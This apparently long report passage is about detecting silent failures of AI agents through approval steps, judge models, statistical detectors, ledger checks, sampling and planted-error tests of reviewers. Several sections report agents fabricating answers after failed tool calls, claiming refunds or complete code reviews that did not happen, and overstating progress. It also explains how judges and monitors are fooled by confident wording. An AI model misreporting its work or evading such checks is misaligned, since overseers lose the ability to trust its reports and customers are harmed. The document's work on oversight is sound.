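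A supervisor who has noticed something odd still has to decide what to do. In their 1999 study, Dekker and Woods asked four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to work through incidents in an imagined future airspace, where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases. In one incident, an aircraft near two crossing streams of traffic sent the code for a radio failure. It had just begun to climb and had also stopped reporting its altitude, so nobody knew how high it was or where it would go.

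One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft immediately. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and would space the traffic more widely than necessary. They considered asking every crew to announce its manoeuvres, but a busy controller could not have listened to them all. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft would have mixed controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same space. A general warning would have helped little, because they could not say what the silent aircraft would do. One of them finally asked whether they had to do anything at all.

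Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence to justify the disruption and has to involve many aircraft, while one who waits will know more but may have too little time to act on it. Experience may not resolve the dilemma, because a successful early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was needed.

Someone supervising an agent has a similar choice. Stopping a long run on a vague suspicion wastes work and may leave a database half changed, while waiting for proof lets later steps build on the error. Unlike an air traffic controller, who can't pause an aircraft, though, a programmer can often pause an agent.

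The study involved only six practitioners, who discussed a static radar picture without a time limit, so it shows what kinds of difficulty can arise but not how often. They could also see from the radio-failure code which aircraft to worry about, and they still could not agree on what to do. A silent failure produces no such code, so the supervisor has to discover the problem before deciding how to respond.

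Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine continuously report how much difficulty it is having with a task, instead of sounding an alarm when it can no longer handle it. An agent could do this by reporting repeated retries or a change of method. This would give the supervisor some warning before a crisis, but only of difficulties that the agent or its software had detected.

### Would management by consent do better?

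If people are so poor at noticing errors afterwards, having them approve each action beforehand may seem safer. The 206 pilots whom Olson and Sarter surveyed for *Automation management strategies* tended to think it was.

Olson and Sarter later tested how well this works in *Management-by-Consent in Human–Machine Systems* (2001). Airline pilots flew simulated descents while receiving clearances from air traffic control. Some clearances contained conflicting goals, and in other cases the automation prepared to carry out a clearance incorrectly. Pilots often missed these problems and let the proposed action go ahead, especially when short of time. They had the most trouble with errors in how the automation carried out a clearance, particularly when it did more than they expected.

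The commission errors in Skitka's study point to the same weakness. The aid proposed actions, and students decided whether to take them. On average, they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though reliable gauges were on the same screen. Requiring consent may therefore replace some omission errors with commission errors, because people approve actions they should have refused.

Consent does have the advantage that each request gives the person a moment to check. Explaining the danger reduced commission errors in Skitka's second experiment, and another of her studies suggests what an approval request should contain. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that a computer told them to shut down one engine while the gauges pointed to a fault in the other. When the students saw both recommendations and knew how reliable each source was, they showed no overall bias towards the computer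 and usually followed the more reliable source. This suggests that people in the simulated flights had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked at them and still preferred the computer's recommendation. An approval screen that shows independent evidence beside the agent's proposal should therefore work better than one that shows only the proposal.

Asking a person to approve an agent's action is most useful when the error is visible in the proposed action. A person who knows the fare rules can stop an airline agent from cancelling a ticket that doesn't qualify, which is especially valuable if the cancellation can't be undone. But frequent requests are tiring, and experienced users in Anthropic's data move towards automatic approval. Magentic-UI asks for approval only before irreversible actions and lets users edit the plan in advance. Neither feature stopped the agent from guessing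 an aquarium's youth price, because the guess was part of its reasoning and didn't trigger a request.

Even careful approval covers only what the agent intends to do. In the earlier refund example, the tool returned "ok" without paying anything, and a person who had approved the payment would have had no sign of this. The office agent proposed the right change to the automatic email reply, but the reply stayed on. Somebody would have had to check the payment record or send a test email to discover these failures.

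Approval also can't catch an action the agent leaves out. If a customer asks for a cancellation and a refund, and the agent proposes only the cancellation, the supervisor sees one reasonable request and approves it. Unless the supervisor remembers what the customer asked for, they won't notice that the refund is missing.

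## Can a separate check raise the alarm that the agent does not?

A company can use software to look for silent failures during or after each run, instead of relying on people to notice them. Which failures the software can find depends on what it observes.

| Check | What it observes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Structured report | The agent's own verdict, in a format a program can read | Anything the agent has misunderstood |
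| Reading model | The record of the run, including messages, tool calls and results | Facts that never entered the record |
| Statistical detector | Words or actions that accompanied failure in past runs | Failures that don't resemble past ones |
| State check | The system the agent was meant to change | Effects that nobody thought to look for |

### Making the agent declare a failure

The easiest option is to make the agent answer a narrow question in a fixed form. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction that requires the agent to write one line before its answer, either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. The instruction lists what counts as a failure, such as an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder or unreadable text. Under the deployment prompt, dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Replies to 92 of the 688 questions changed from dishonest to honest,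 and one changed from honest to dishonest.

Telling the model to verify the tool's output, without giving it anything to write if the check failed, helped less, and 6.54% of replies were still dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly lacked a permitted alternative to answering. The same seems to have been true of many of Dip and colleagues' agents.

Any program can search for the line. More than 99.6% of the agent's replies were honest when it wrote FAILED, but it fabricated an answer almost half the time when it left the line out, so the software should treat a missing line as an exception too. The instruction was less effective in other prompts. With CrewAI's prompt, the share of dishonest replies fell from 28.29% to 6.09% in the eight subject areas held back for testing.

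Every tool call in this benchmark failed, so the results don't show how often an agent would write FAILED after a successful call. A company should measure this before relying on the FAILED line, because Dip and colleagues' models refused to answer most questions about a healthy catalogue once they had to test its counts.

The line works because the tool's response contains the evidence of failure, and the agent only has to compare that response with the question. Suppose instead that a customer wants her money back, but the agent thinks she wants travel credit. Every call returns a usable value, so the agent writes OK, which is true of the retrieval. A broader line about the whole task would not help much, because the agent would base it on the same misunderstanding.

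Agents misreport work even when they can admit failure, as the AppWorld agents did despite having a "fail" status. Tosato asked coding agents to report how they had scoped their reviews, but in 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything.

### Asking another model to read the run

Another option is to give the record of the run to a second language model, usually called a judge, and ask whether the agent did the job. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on about 300 tau2-bench runs. Each judge had to tell false successes from real ones under five prompts. One prompt showed the whole run, and the others removed the agent's closing message, removed everything the agent had written, added a checklist, or told the judge to go through the run turn by turn.

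The best AUROC of any combination was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. It came from Sonnet 4.5 reading runs without the closing message. Sonnet scored 0.63 when shown the full task specification, including the expected actions, so missing task information was not the main problem.

Advani's explanation is that judges take confident closing language as evidence of completion. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored runs with phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs with an admission of failure, whatever the true outcome. This is probably only part of the explanation, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64 and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. The judges may also have had trouble following a long series of database changes.

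Judges seem to do better with specific questions. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, used a judge that checked each airline run against written statements of what should happen. It caught 38 of 42 failed runs and wrongly rejected 8 of 38 successful ones. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that a judge with correctness criteria could generally spot false claims of success. In one case, an agent had to email a new employee with the staff handbook attached. The agent claimed success, but the judge found that it had not met the criterion.

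These results don't directly contradict Advani's. Wang and Qi tested all failed runs, including those where the agent admitted failure, which a judge can easily recognise. Their airline test covered only 20 tasks, and all four missed failures came from one of them. But a company whose agent does the same few jobs every day could write such statements once and reuse them. It might also get better results than Advani did by using newer judges, since his were mostly models from 2024 and early 2025.

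Even a very capable model can't find evidence that isn't in the text it reads. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a web page to increase sign-ups from simulated users. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them sign-ups stayed level or fell. A stronger model then acted as judge. It could read the complete files, the latest changes and its own past decisions, and its prompt included a warning that attractive additions might put users off. Of the changes it accepted, 44% reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

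On another task, where anyone could verify success from the file, the same judge accepted no false progress. Park and Choi conclude that access to the relevant facts matters more than the judge's ability. Their experiment is a small pilot, and a formula determined how the simulated users behaved, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The distinction is still useful because a judge can find a missing attachment in a log of tool calls but can't tell from the log whether the email arrived.

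### Learning from past failures

Advani trained simple statistical classifiers to detect failure from the frequency of words and word pairs in closing messages, without interpreting the run itself. The training data came from past runs whose outcomes he knew. On tasks absent from that data, his main version reached an AUROC of 0.83. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

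The detector uses much the same text as the judges, but it has the advantage of having been trained on which phrases accompanied failure in this kind of work. Advani had identified false successes by searching closing messages for set phrases, so the detector might simply have relearned that search. But removing the 30 most useful words and phrases hardly changed its score. In an easier test, where the same tasks could appear in both training and testing, a version that was never given the closing message scored 0.92, compared with 0.93 for one trained on that message alone.

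Advani's AppWorld scores, 0.95 for the detector and at most 0.54 for the judges, are much less relevant because they measure how well each separates false successes from honest failures. A supervisor could tell these apart by reading the status the agent wrote. A perfect judge of completion would score 0.5 because it would reject both kinds of run.

Whether a detector keeps working depends on what changes after training:

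| Change since training | AUROC on tau2-bench |
|---|---|
| New tasks in the same kinds of work | 0.83 |
| A new family of models | 0.91 on average |
| From airline to retail work, or the reverse | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| From 2024 agents to recent ones | 0.73 |

The 0.91 is probably higher than the detector would score on a new agent doing new tasks, because it had already seen other models attempt the same tasks. The fall to 0.70 or below suggests that much of what the detector learned was vocabulary specific to airlines or shops. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new kind of work, a simple linear version recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. Somebody has to find out how those runs really ended in order to label them, so a company needs a more reliable way of checking outcomes to maintain a detector.

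When the detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The best judge caught 13% of the false successes in its own test runs, and 58% of its flags were correct. The judge's share of correct flags was higher only because nearly half of its test runs were false successes, compared with about 7% of the detector's. At the detector's rate of false successes, only about 11% of the judge's flags would have been correct.

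### How many flags would a supervisor get?

The rarer the failures, the larger the share of false alarms among the flags. Suppose *q*, the unflagged error rate, is 2%, and a detector catches 80% of the silent failures and wrongly flags 10% of the successful runs. For every 1,000 runs without a signal, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
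| Succeeded | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags, or 14%, are real. Among the runs that remain unflagged, *q* falls to 4 in 886, or about 0.45%.

The detector makes reviewing worthwhile, even at seven reviews for each real failure. At the prices in the earlier example, a check is worth its cost only when *q* is above 4.8%. Without the detector, *q* was 2%, so no run was worth checking. The 114 flagged runs have a failure rate of 14%, so they are worth checking, but the other 886 are not.

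The reviewers still have to find the errors. If they catch only 39%, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did with silent defects, the threshold rises to about 12% and reviewing the flags is only just worth the money. Reviewers would find about six of the 16 failures, leaving 14 of the original 20 undetected. The 0.45% would still be correct for the unflagged runs, but it would greatly understate the rate of undetected failures in the whole output.

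With failures this rare, reducing false alarms helps the supervisor more than catching a few more failures. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of successful runs instead of 10%, the supervisor would get about 26 flags, 16 of them for real failures. People would also be more likely to take the flags seriously.

### Checking the system itself

A state check can avoid most false alarms because it examines the result directly. For the agent that announced a $686 refund, the check could work as follows in an invented booking system.

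It begins by working out what should be true. According to the booking record, the customer paid $686 by card, and the fare rules allow a full refund. A separate program, with permission to read the payment ledger but not to change it, then runs a query:

```sql
SELECT amount, card_id, status
FROM payments
WHERE booking_id = 'K7Q2' AND type = 'refund';
```

Finally, the program compares the answer with what should be true.

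| Result of the query | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One refund of $686, to the right card, settled | The customer got her refund | None |
| No refund | False success | Alarm |
| $68.60, or another card | The agent made the wrong refund | Alarm |
| Two refunds | The agent paid twice | Alarm |
| One correct refund, still pending | Too early to tell | Query again later |
| The query fails | The state is unknown | Alarm |

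The program must not take the expected amount from the agent's message. If it did, an agent that refunded $68.60 and reported it accurately would pass even if that was the wrong amount. A benchmark comes with the right answer, but a company has to work it out from its own records and rules, which may be difficult. A simpler check that only compares the agent's claim with the ledger is still useful because it would catch the missing refund, though not a refund that the customer should never have received.

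The last row of the table matters because software can easily treat a failed check as one that found nothing. Wu spent weeks investigating a backup fault with diagnostic tools that the operating system was silently blocking. The tools returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal.

### What makes a check independent?

A second program isn't an independent check if it relies on information the agent controls. Park and Choi required the sign-up figures to come from a separate process and to be stored where the agent couldn't write. They put the agent and the figures on separate networks and tested the separation before every run. The test passed only if a trusted program could fetch a secret string from the protected side and the agent could not.

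Few companies can keep an agent completely away from the records used to check it, since an agent that issues refunds needs some way to change the payment records. If it can write to the ledger directly, it could create an entry for money that never moved. The bank's or card processor's record would then be better evidence, because it comes from another organisation and reflects the actual transfer.

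*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends a similar separation for software. The agent proposes a change, one controller runs the tests in a clean environment, and another releases the change only if the tests pass. Each test result applies only to the exact version of the code that was tested. Otherwise the agent could edit a file after the tests and get the edited version released using the old version's result.

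### What a state check misses

A check that looks only at a refund will miss an address the agent changed on another booking. tau2-bench can catch such side effects by comparing the final state of its database with the correct one. In a working business, other people and programs constantly change the database, so the company would have to log every row the agent changed and compare that log with the changes the company expected. Even this would not cover an email the agent sent to the wrong customer.

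A state check can also confirm the wrong goal. Park and Choi's check was independent of the agent, but its formula for sign-ups depended only on whether the page had a clear button, how large the button was, how many steps the form had and how long the text was. A short page containing lies would have scored as well as a truthful one.

Some work has no end state to query. Jarmak's examples are architecture proposals, interface critiques and threat models, which list the ways someone might attack a system. A company can still check parts of such work. Tosato's log check, for example, counted a file as read if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls. This catches an agent that never opened a file, but not one that looked at one line and ignored the rest.

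### Proving that a check fires

Checks can fail silently too. Jarmak warns that a test program may report success after finding no tests to run. The supervisor then gets the same green result as when hundreds of tests have passed. In Wu's system, 67 checks did nothing for months. The code for each was in one field of a configuration file, but the program that ran the checks read a different field, found it empty and recorded a pass.

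Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking the system. For every new check, the team introduces the fault it should detect, confirms that the alarm goes off, and then restores the system. One new check did not fail when it should have, and investigating it led the team to the other 67. The same practice also exposed checks that had searched for a piece of text and found it in their own code.

Wang and Qi found a similar fault in a model that scored training data for an automated system. The model was supposed to penalise data that came mostly from a few examples. In the version in use, it scored 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data, and the score stayed the same when the researchers removed every mention of balance from its prompt. They recommend routinely testing a check by removing the property it is meant to measure and seeing whether the result changes.

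A more exact instruction fixed the scorer. When the prompt set a maximum score for cases where one example supplied more than half of the data, the scorer stayed within that limit in all 30 matched runs, which it had never done under the original wording.

For the refund check, a tester could delete a refund from a copy of the ledger and wait for the alarm. It is best to continue the test until a person receives the message, because in Wu's system three alarms failed during the outage that silenced the gateway. A successful test shows only that the check can detect that fault in the system as it was that day, so the team has to repeat the test after changes.

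### Failures that nobody anticipated

Wu also asked how much the automated rules had helped. For the first 15 incidents, the team examined whether the rules already in place could have caught the failure and whether the rules added afterwards would prevent a repeat.

| Finding | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Existing rules could have prevented it | 0 of 15 |
| Existing rules gave a partial early warning | 2 of 15 |
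| New rules would wholly or largely block a recurrence | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Nobody had thought of checking for that kind of problem | 12 of 15 |

Wu's collection leaves out any fault that a rule caught in time, so the zero is weaker evidence against the rules than it looks. The 87% is the rule writers' own judgement of what their new rules would do. The 12 incidents that nobody had thought to check for are more informative, because they suggest that running the existing rules more often or more carefully would have achieved little. Wu concludes that such rules are good at preventing repeat failures but poor at predicting new ones.

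This seems to conflict with the case for monitoring in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a 2025 report from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups. The report calls for automated systems that follow an agent's behaviour in real time, flag anomalies, and either stop the agent or bring in a human. Srikumar argues more sharply in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that constraints on agents work only for failures people can predict, and that monitoring exists for the rest.

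Wu's rules show that monitoring can also depend on prediction, though how much depends on what the monitor looks for. A rule against malformed characters in scraped text would have caught one cause of the invented "Hugging Face platform crisis". A check that every event in the digest had a source could have caught the false story whatever its cause. The refund query also works whether the model lied, the tool did nothing or a network connection dropped. Checks on outcomes therefore protect against many unforeseen causes, but someone still has to anticipate the outcome to check for.

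A model that reads the agent's output can sometimes catch problems that rule-based checks miss, since it doesn't need a separate rule for each one. Wu added one that reviews the previous day's output, and it found several real faults, including a fabrication. It also had bugs. It once wrongly reported that a document had been cut short, because it saw only a sample of the text.

The Partnership's argument is strongest on timing, because a refund query can run only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has deleted the only copy of a file. The report recommends stronger monitoring when the stakes are high, when an action is hard to reverse and when the agent has more freedom to choose its tools. It also calls for separate controls before an action, during it and across several steps. Reddy and colleagues' cancellation rule is an example of a control that runs before an action.

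The report acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. A live monitor also needs a usable record of what the agent is doing. In its later report *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI found that current agent frameworks do not consistently produce the records companies need. A company that can't yet monitor its agents live can still check its own ledger after each refund.

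## How much unflagged work should a person inspect?

Automated checks miss some silent failures, so people still have to inspect some unflagged runs. Many companies already depend on this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

How many runs a supervisor should inspect depends on whether the goal is to estimate the unflagged error rate, *q*, or to catch individual errors before they do harm. A few hundred randomly chosen runs are often enough for a rough estimate, even if the agent completes a million. To catch individual errors, the supervisor may have to inspect every run of a certain kind.

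### Estimating the error rate

Suppose a reviewer inspects *n* randomly chosen runs that raised no exception signal. Each run is free of errors with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance that the whole sample is free of errors is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one error, that figure has to be 5%, which gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*)

If *q* is 2%, the reviewer needs to inspect 149 runs. Rarer errors require much larger samples. Imperfect reviewers also need larger samples, because someone who notices 60% of errors will find them at a rate of only 0.6 × *q*.

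| Unflagged error rate (*q*) | Runs needed if the reviewer notices every error | Runs needed if the reviewer notices 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

At $5 a review, inspection by a reviewer who catches 60% of failures would cost about $1,250 if *q* is 2% and about $25,000 if *q* is 0.1%. These costs hardly depend on how much work the agent does, as long as the sample is a small part of it.

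If the reviewer finds no errors, the same equation gives an upper limit for *q*. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q* when *q* is small. *Missing data as data* credits this *rule of three* to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A supervisor who inspects 300 runs and finds no errors can be 95% confident that *q* is no higher than about 1%. The rule suits samples of more than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula that works for other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

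Drug researchers use the rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says regulators advise against estimating how common a side effect is from the reports that doctors and patients happen to send in. Customer complaints are an equally poor basis for estimating *q*. The article also warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Thirty clean runs, for instance, give a limit of 10%, even if the agent almost never fails.

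A clean sample is also weaker evidence when the reviewer misses errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a finding of no harm. If a reviewer notices 60% of errors, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 5, and the upper limit on the error rate after 300 clean runs rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

A sample large enough to contain an error may still be too small to measure *q* well. If a perfect reviewer finds three errors in 150 runs, the best estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval extends from about 0.4% to almost 6%. In the earlier example, checking every run was worthwhile once *q* exceeded 4.8%, so this sample wouldn't be enough to decide whether to check them all. Measuring a *q* of 2% to within one percentage point would take about 750 runs.

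### Catching individual errors

Whether it pays to inspect a run depends on four quantities: the unflagged error rate *q*, the reviewer's detection rate *d*, the loss *L* that the reviewer prevents by catching an error, and the cost *c* of a review. On average, a review prevents a loss of *q* × *d* × *L*, so it is worth the money when:

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

This is the earlier threshold for checking, adjusted for the errors that reviewers miss. If *q* is 2%, the reviewer notices 60% of errors and a review costs $5, the loss has to exceed $5 / (0.02 × 0.6), or about $417. With the 39% detection rate from Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, the threshold rises to about $640.

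Now suppose the agent completes *N* similar runs and the company inspects a share *x* of them. If each review costs the same and prevents the same expected loss, the net gain is:

*x* × *N* × (*q* × *d* × *L* − *c*)

The part in brackets does not depend on *x*. If it is positive, every review adds to the gain and the company should inspect all the runs. If it is negative, every review loses money and the company should inspect none, at least for catching errors.

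A flat policy of reviewing 10% of everything is never the best way to catch errors. If 2% of runs contain an error (*q* = 2%), 1,000 runs contain 20 errors. A random sample of 100 runs will contain about two of them. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors in the runs they review will find an average of 1.2, so about 94% of the errors get through.

The same policy can produce an estimate of *q*, but it rarely leads to a sensible number of inspections. Ten per cent of 1,000 runs is 100, fewer than the 249 in the table. If the agent completes 100,000 runs, the company will inspect 10,000, about 40 times the number in the table.

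The all-or-nothing result assumes that costs and benefits stay proportional, but they don't always. Finding a recurring error, like the one in the weekly data export, may save far more than the loss from one bad file, while inspecting the next ten files adds little. It therefore makes sense to inspect a few outputs from every new kind of job, and again after every model update, even where routine inspection isn't worthwhile.

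If reviewers don't have time to inspect everything worth inspecting, the company should start with the work where each dollar spent on review prevents the largest expected loss.

### Sorting tasks by consequence and reversibility

An agent's tasks usually differ too much to share one *q* and one *L*. The table below describes an invented company whose agent completes 10,000 unflagged runs a month. Reviews cost $5 each and catch 60% of errors.

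| Task | Runs | *q* | Preventable loss per error | Expected saving per review | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies that staff edit before sending | 6,000 | 5% | $20 | $0.60 | A sample |
| Reversible changes to customer records | 3,000 | 2% | $150 | $1.80 | A sample |
| Refunds | 900 | 2% | $600 | $7.20 | All |
| Permanent deletions | 100 | 0.5% | $20,000 | $60.00 | All, beforehand |

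The drafts need the least inspection, despite having the highest error rate. Reviewing one of the deletions, which have the lowest error rate, is worth 100 times as much as reviewing a draft.

Inspecting a random 10% of all runs would cost the company $5,000 for 1,000 reviews and prevent about $2,150 in losses. Spending the same $5,000 on inspecting every refund and every deletion would prevent about $12,500.

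Whether an error can be reversed affects how large the loss is and when a review can prevent it. An error in a customer record does little harm if someone can restore the old value. A reviewer can prevent the $20,000 loss from a permanent deletion only if they see the request before the agent carries it out. For the few tasks that can't be undone, the company has to go back to management by consent.

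The company still needs random samples of the drafts and record changes, since their error rates could rise until inspection becomes worthwhile. It should sample each separately. A single random sample of 250 runs from the whole output would include only about 75 record changes, and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one error among them.

Selection within each class also has to be random. Reviewers who choose for themselves may pick short runs or subjects they know, while the errors may be in long runs or unfamiliar subjects. Software can choose the sample before anyone has seen the output.

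Separate samples of equal size distort the overall average. In the invented company, averaging the four error rates gives 2.4%, but the true overall rate is 3.8% because most of the runs are drafts. To correct this, the company has to weight each rate by the number of runs it represents.

Jarmak illustrates the same trade-off with the calibration of a model that grades work. If 2% of items are defective, a natural sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Sampling 40 defective and 40 non-defective items gives a steadier measurement, but the results need reweighting before they describe ordinary work.

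### Inspecting only what the agent doubts

Reviewers can catch more errors by inspecting the runs that the agent rates as uncertain than by inspecting a random sample. Suppose 20 of 1,000 unflagged runs contain errors, and the agent gives low confidence ratings to 100 runs, eight of which contain errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors in the runs they inspect will find about five in those 100, compared with about one in a random 100.

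But nobody looks at the other 12 errors, which the agent made with confidence. The agent may make some of them every time, like the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found hard to detect. Reviewers also can't tell how many confident errors there are. If an update makes the agent more confident but no more accurate, the agent might rate only 50 runs as uncertain, with two errors among them. Reviewers would then find about one error instead of five, and the agent would appear to have improved.

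A company can avoid this mistake by also inspecting a random sample of the confident runs. The sample would show whether the agent's low confidence still predicts its errors. How well it does so probably has a large effect on how much review a company needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. Such a small difference in accuracy can hardly explain that gap, so one system may have been better at identifying the cases it was likely to get wrong.

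### Planting errors to test the reviewers

All these calculations use the reviewer's detection rate, *d*, which reviewers can't judge themselves. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more useful than their confidence, but not enough to replace measuring *d*. The ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 on tasks where participants caught the defect and 3.49 where they missed it.

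A company can measure *d* by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers find. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes this for companies that use agents to develop new AI models. A tester might insert a code change with a hidden backdoor and see whether it gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

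Apollo has tested some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors in this way. According to Pistillo and colleagues, no company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors pass on. In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Because those 50 were all flagged, they can't be used to estimate *q* for the millions of transcripts the monitors didn't flag.

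Airports have long used planted errors to test security screeners. X-ray machines at many checkpoints insert stored images of guns, bombs and knives into the images of passengers' bags and record whether the screeners notice them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threats. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

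The 88% may overstate how well the screeners would find a real weapon. When 51 of them rated a sample of 600 planted images, they judged 34% to have a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene. These problems were much more common in images of loose items in a tray (65%) than in images of bags (8%). For example, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it. Screeners who learn to spot such oddities can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

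Planted threats also give screeners something to find. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when about 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects, decided more quickly that nothing was there and raised fewer false alarms. They were less willing to say they saw a target. Targets are even rarer for radiologists. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it.

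Someone who reviews an agent's work at a *q* of 2% is also searching for rare targets. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their experiment. One said they checked the system's work at first but became "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. Faulty code was far more common in the experiment than one run in 50, so reviewers who see errors that rarely may catch fewer than 39% of the silent ones.

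Planting errors may counteract this, but it also changes what the company measures. If a tester adds 20 errors to 1,000 runs that already contain 20, reviewers face twice the normal error rate and may be more alert than usual. If the company then stops planting errors, it can't assume that *d* will stay the same.

People also behave differently when they know they are taking a test. Forensic laboratories have this problem with routine proficiency tests, which differ from ordinary casework in packaging and paperwork, according to *Blind testing in firearms*. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore sends its analysts samples disguised as real cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that staff first studied how evidence normally reaches each section. Planted errors in an agent's work should likewise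 reach reviewers through the usual queue, in the agent's usual style. The tester has to keep a record of the errors and remove any that reviewers miss before the work reaches a customer.

Which errors a company plants matters as much as how well it disguises them. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. Human reviewers might have a different weakness, but a company that plants only wrong numbers won't find out whether its reviewers notice a missing refund.

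Litvak also cautions that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. An agent's silent failures have already passed its own checks and any automated ones, so they may be harder to spot than errors a tester invents. Real failures that reviewers once missed are probably the best models for planted errors.

Even a good test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they find 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%. At a *q* of 2%, the minimum loss that justifies a $5 review could then be from about $340 to $560. That range is narrow enough to justify inspecting every permanent deletion and no drafts, but it doesn't settle whether to inspect a task where an error would lose $450.

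### How often to look, and when to take over

When an agent works continuously, the supervisor has to decide how long to wait between checks. Sheridan's *On how often the supervisor should sample* (1970) gives a procedure for choosing this interval. In his model, the supervisor takes a reading of the process, resets the controls using the best information available, and waits. Before each look, the supervisor calculates how much a new reading would improve the next decision, averaged over all the readings that might come back. The best interval balances that improvement against the burden of looking.

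A much simpler case than Sheridan's shows the trade-off. Suppose a recurring job develops *g* hidden faults a day on average, each fault costs *k* dollars a day until someone finds it, and an inspection costs *c* and always finds it. With an inspection every *T* days, a fault lasts *T*/2 days on average. The total cost per day is therefore *c*/*T* + *gkT*/2, which is lowest when:

*T* = √(2*c* / *gk*)

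If an inspection costs $5, a fault occurs once every 50 days, and an undetected fault loses $20 a day, the supervisor should inspect every five days. If inspections cost four times as much, the best interval doubles to ten days. If they still cost $5 but the supervisor catches an existing fault only 60% of the time, the best interval shortens to about three days.

People don't necessarily choose the best interval. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) had people predict a randomly changing signal while paying for each look and for each error. Participants tended to avoid long intervals even when a long one would have been best. In the flight experiments, by contrast, people with an aid looked too little. Perhaps this is because Sheridan and Rouse's participants had only the signal to attend to, whereas the pilots and students had other work.

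Sheridan's model and the simple formula both assume that a supervisor learns something useful about the process by inspecting it. The more recent model in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this information arrives without inspection. In that model, a project can switch between an autonomous agent and a human working with AI assistance. The human is more reliable but costs more, and each handover also has a cost.

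In Yan and colleagues' model, errors cluster because each incident temporarily raises the chance of another. For example, a coding agent might misread a test, edit the wrong file and then be misled by the result. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process. The researchers tested the idea on logs from coding agents and on a benchmark of multi-step tasks. On both, a model that used past incidents predicted later ones better than a model that ignored them. They call this analysis exploratory, and the coding test covered only 52 incidents in 78 sessions.

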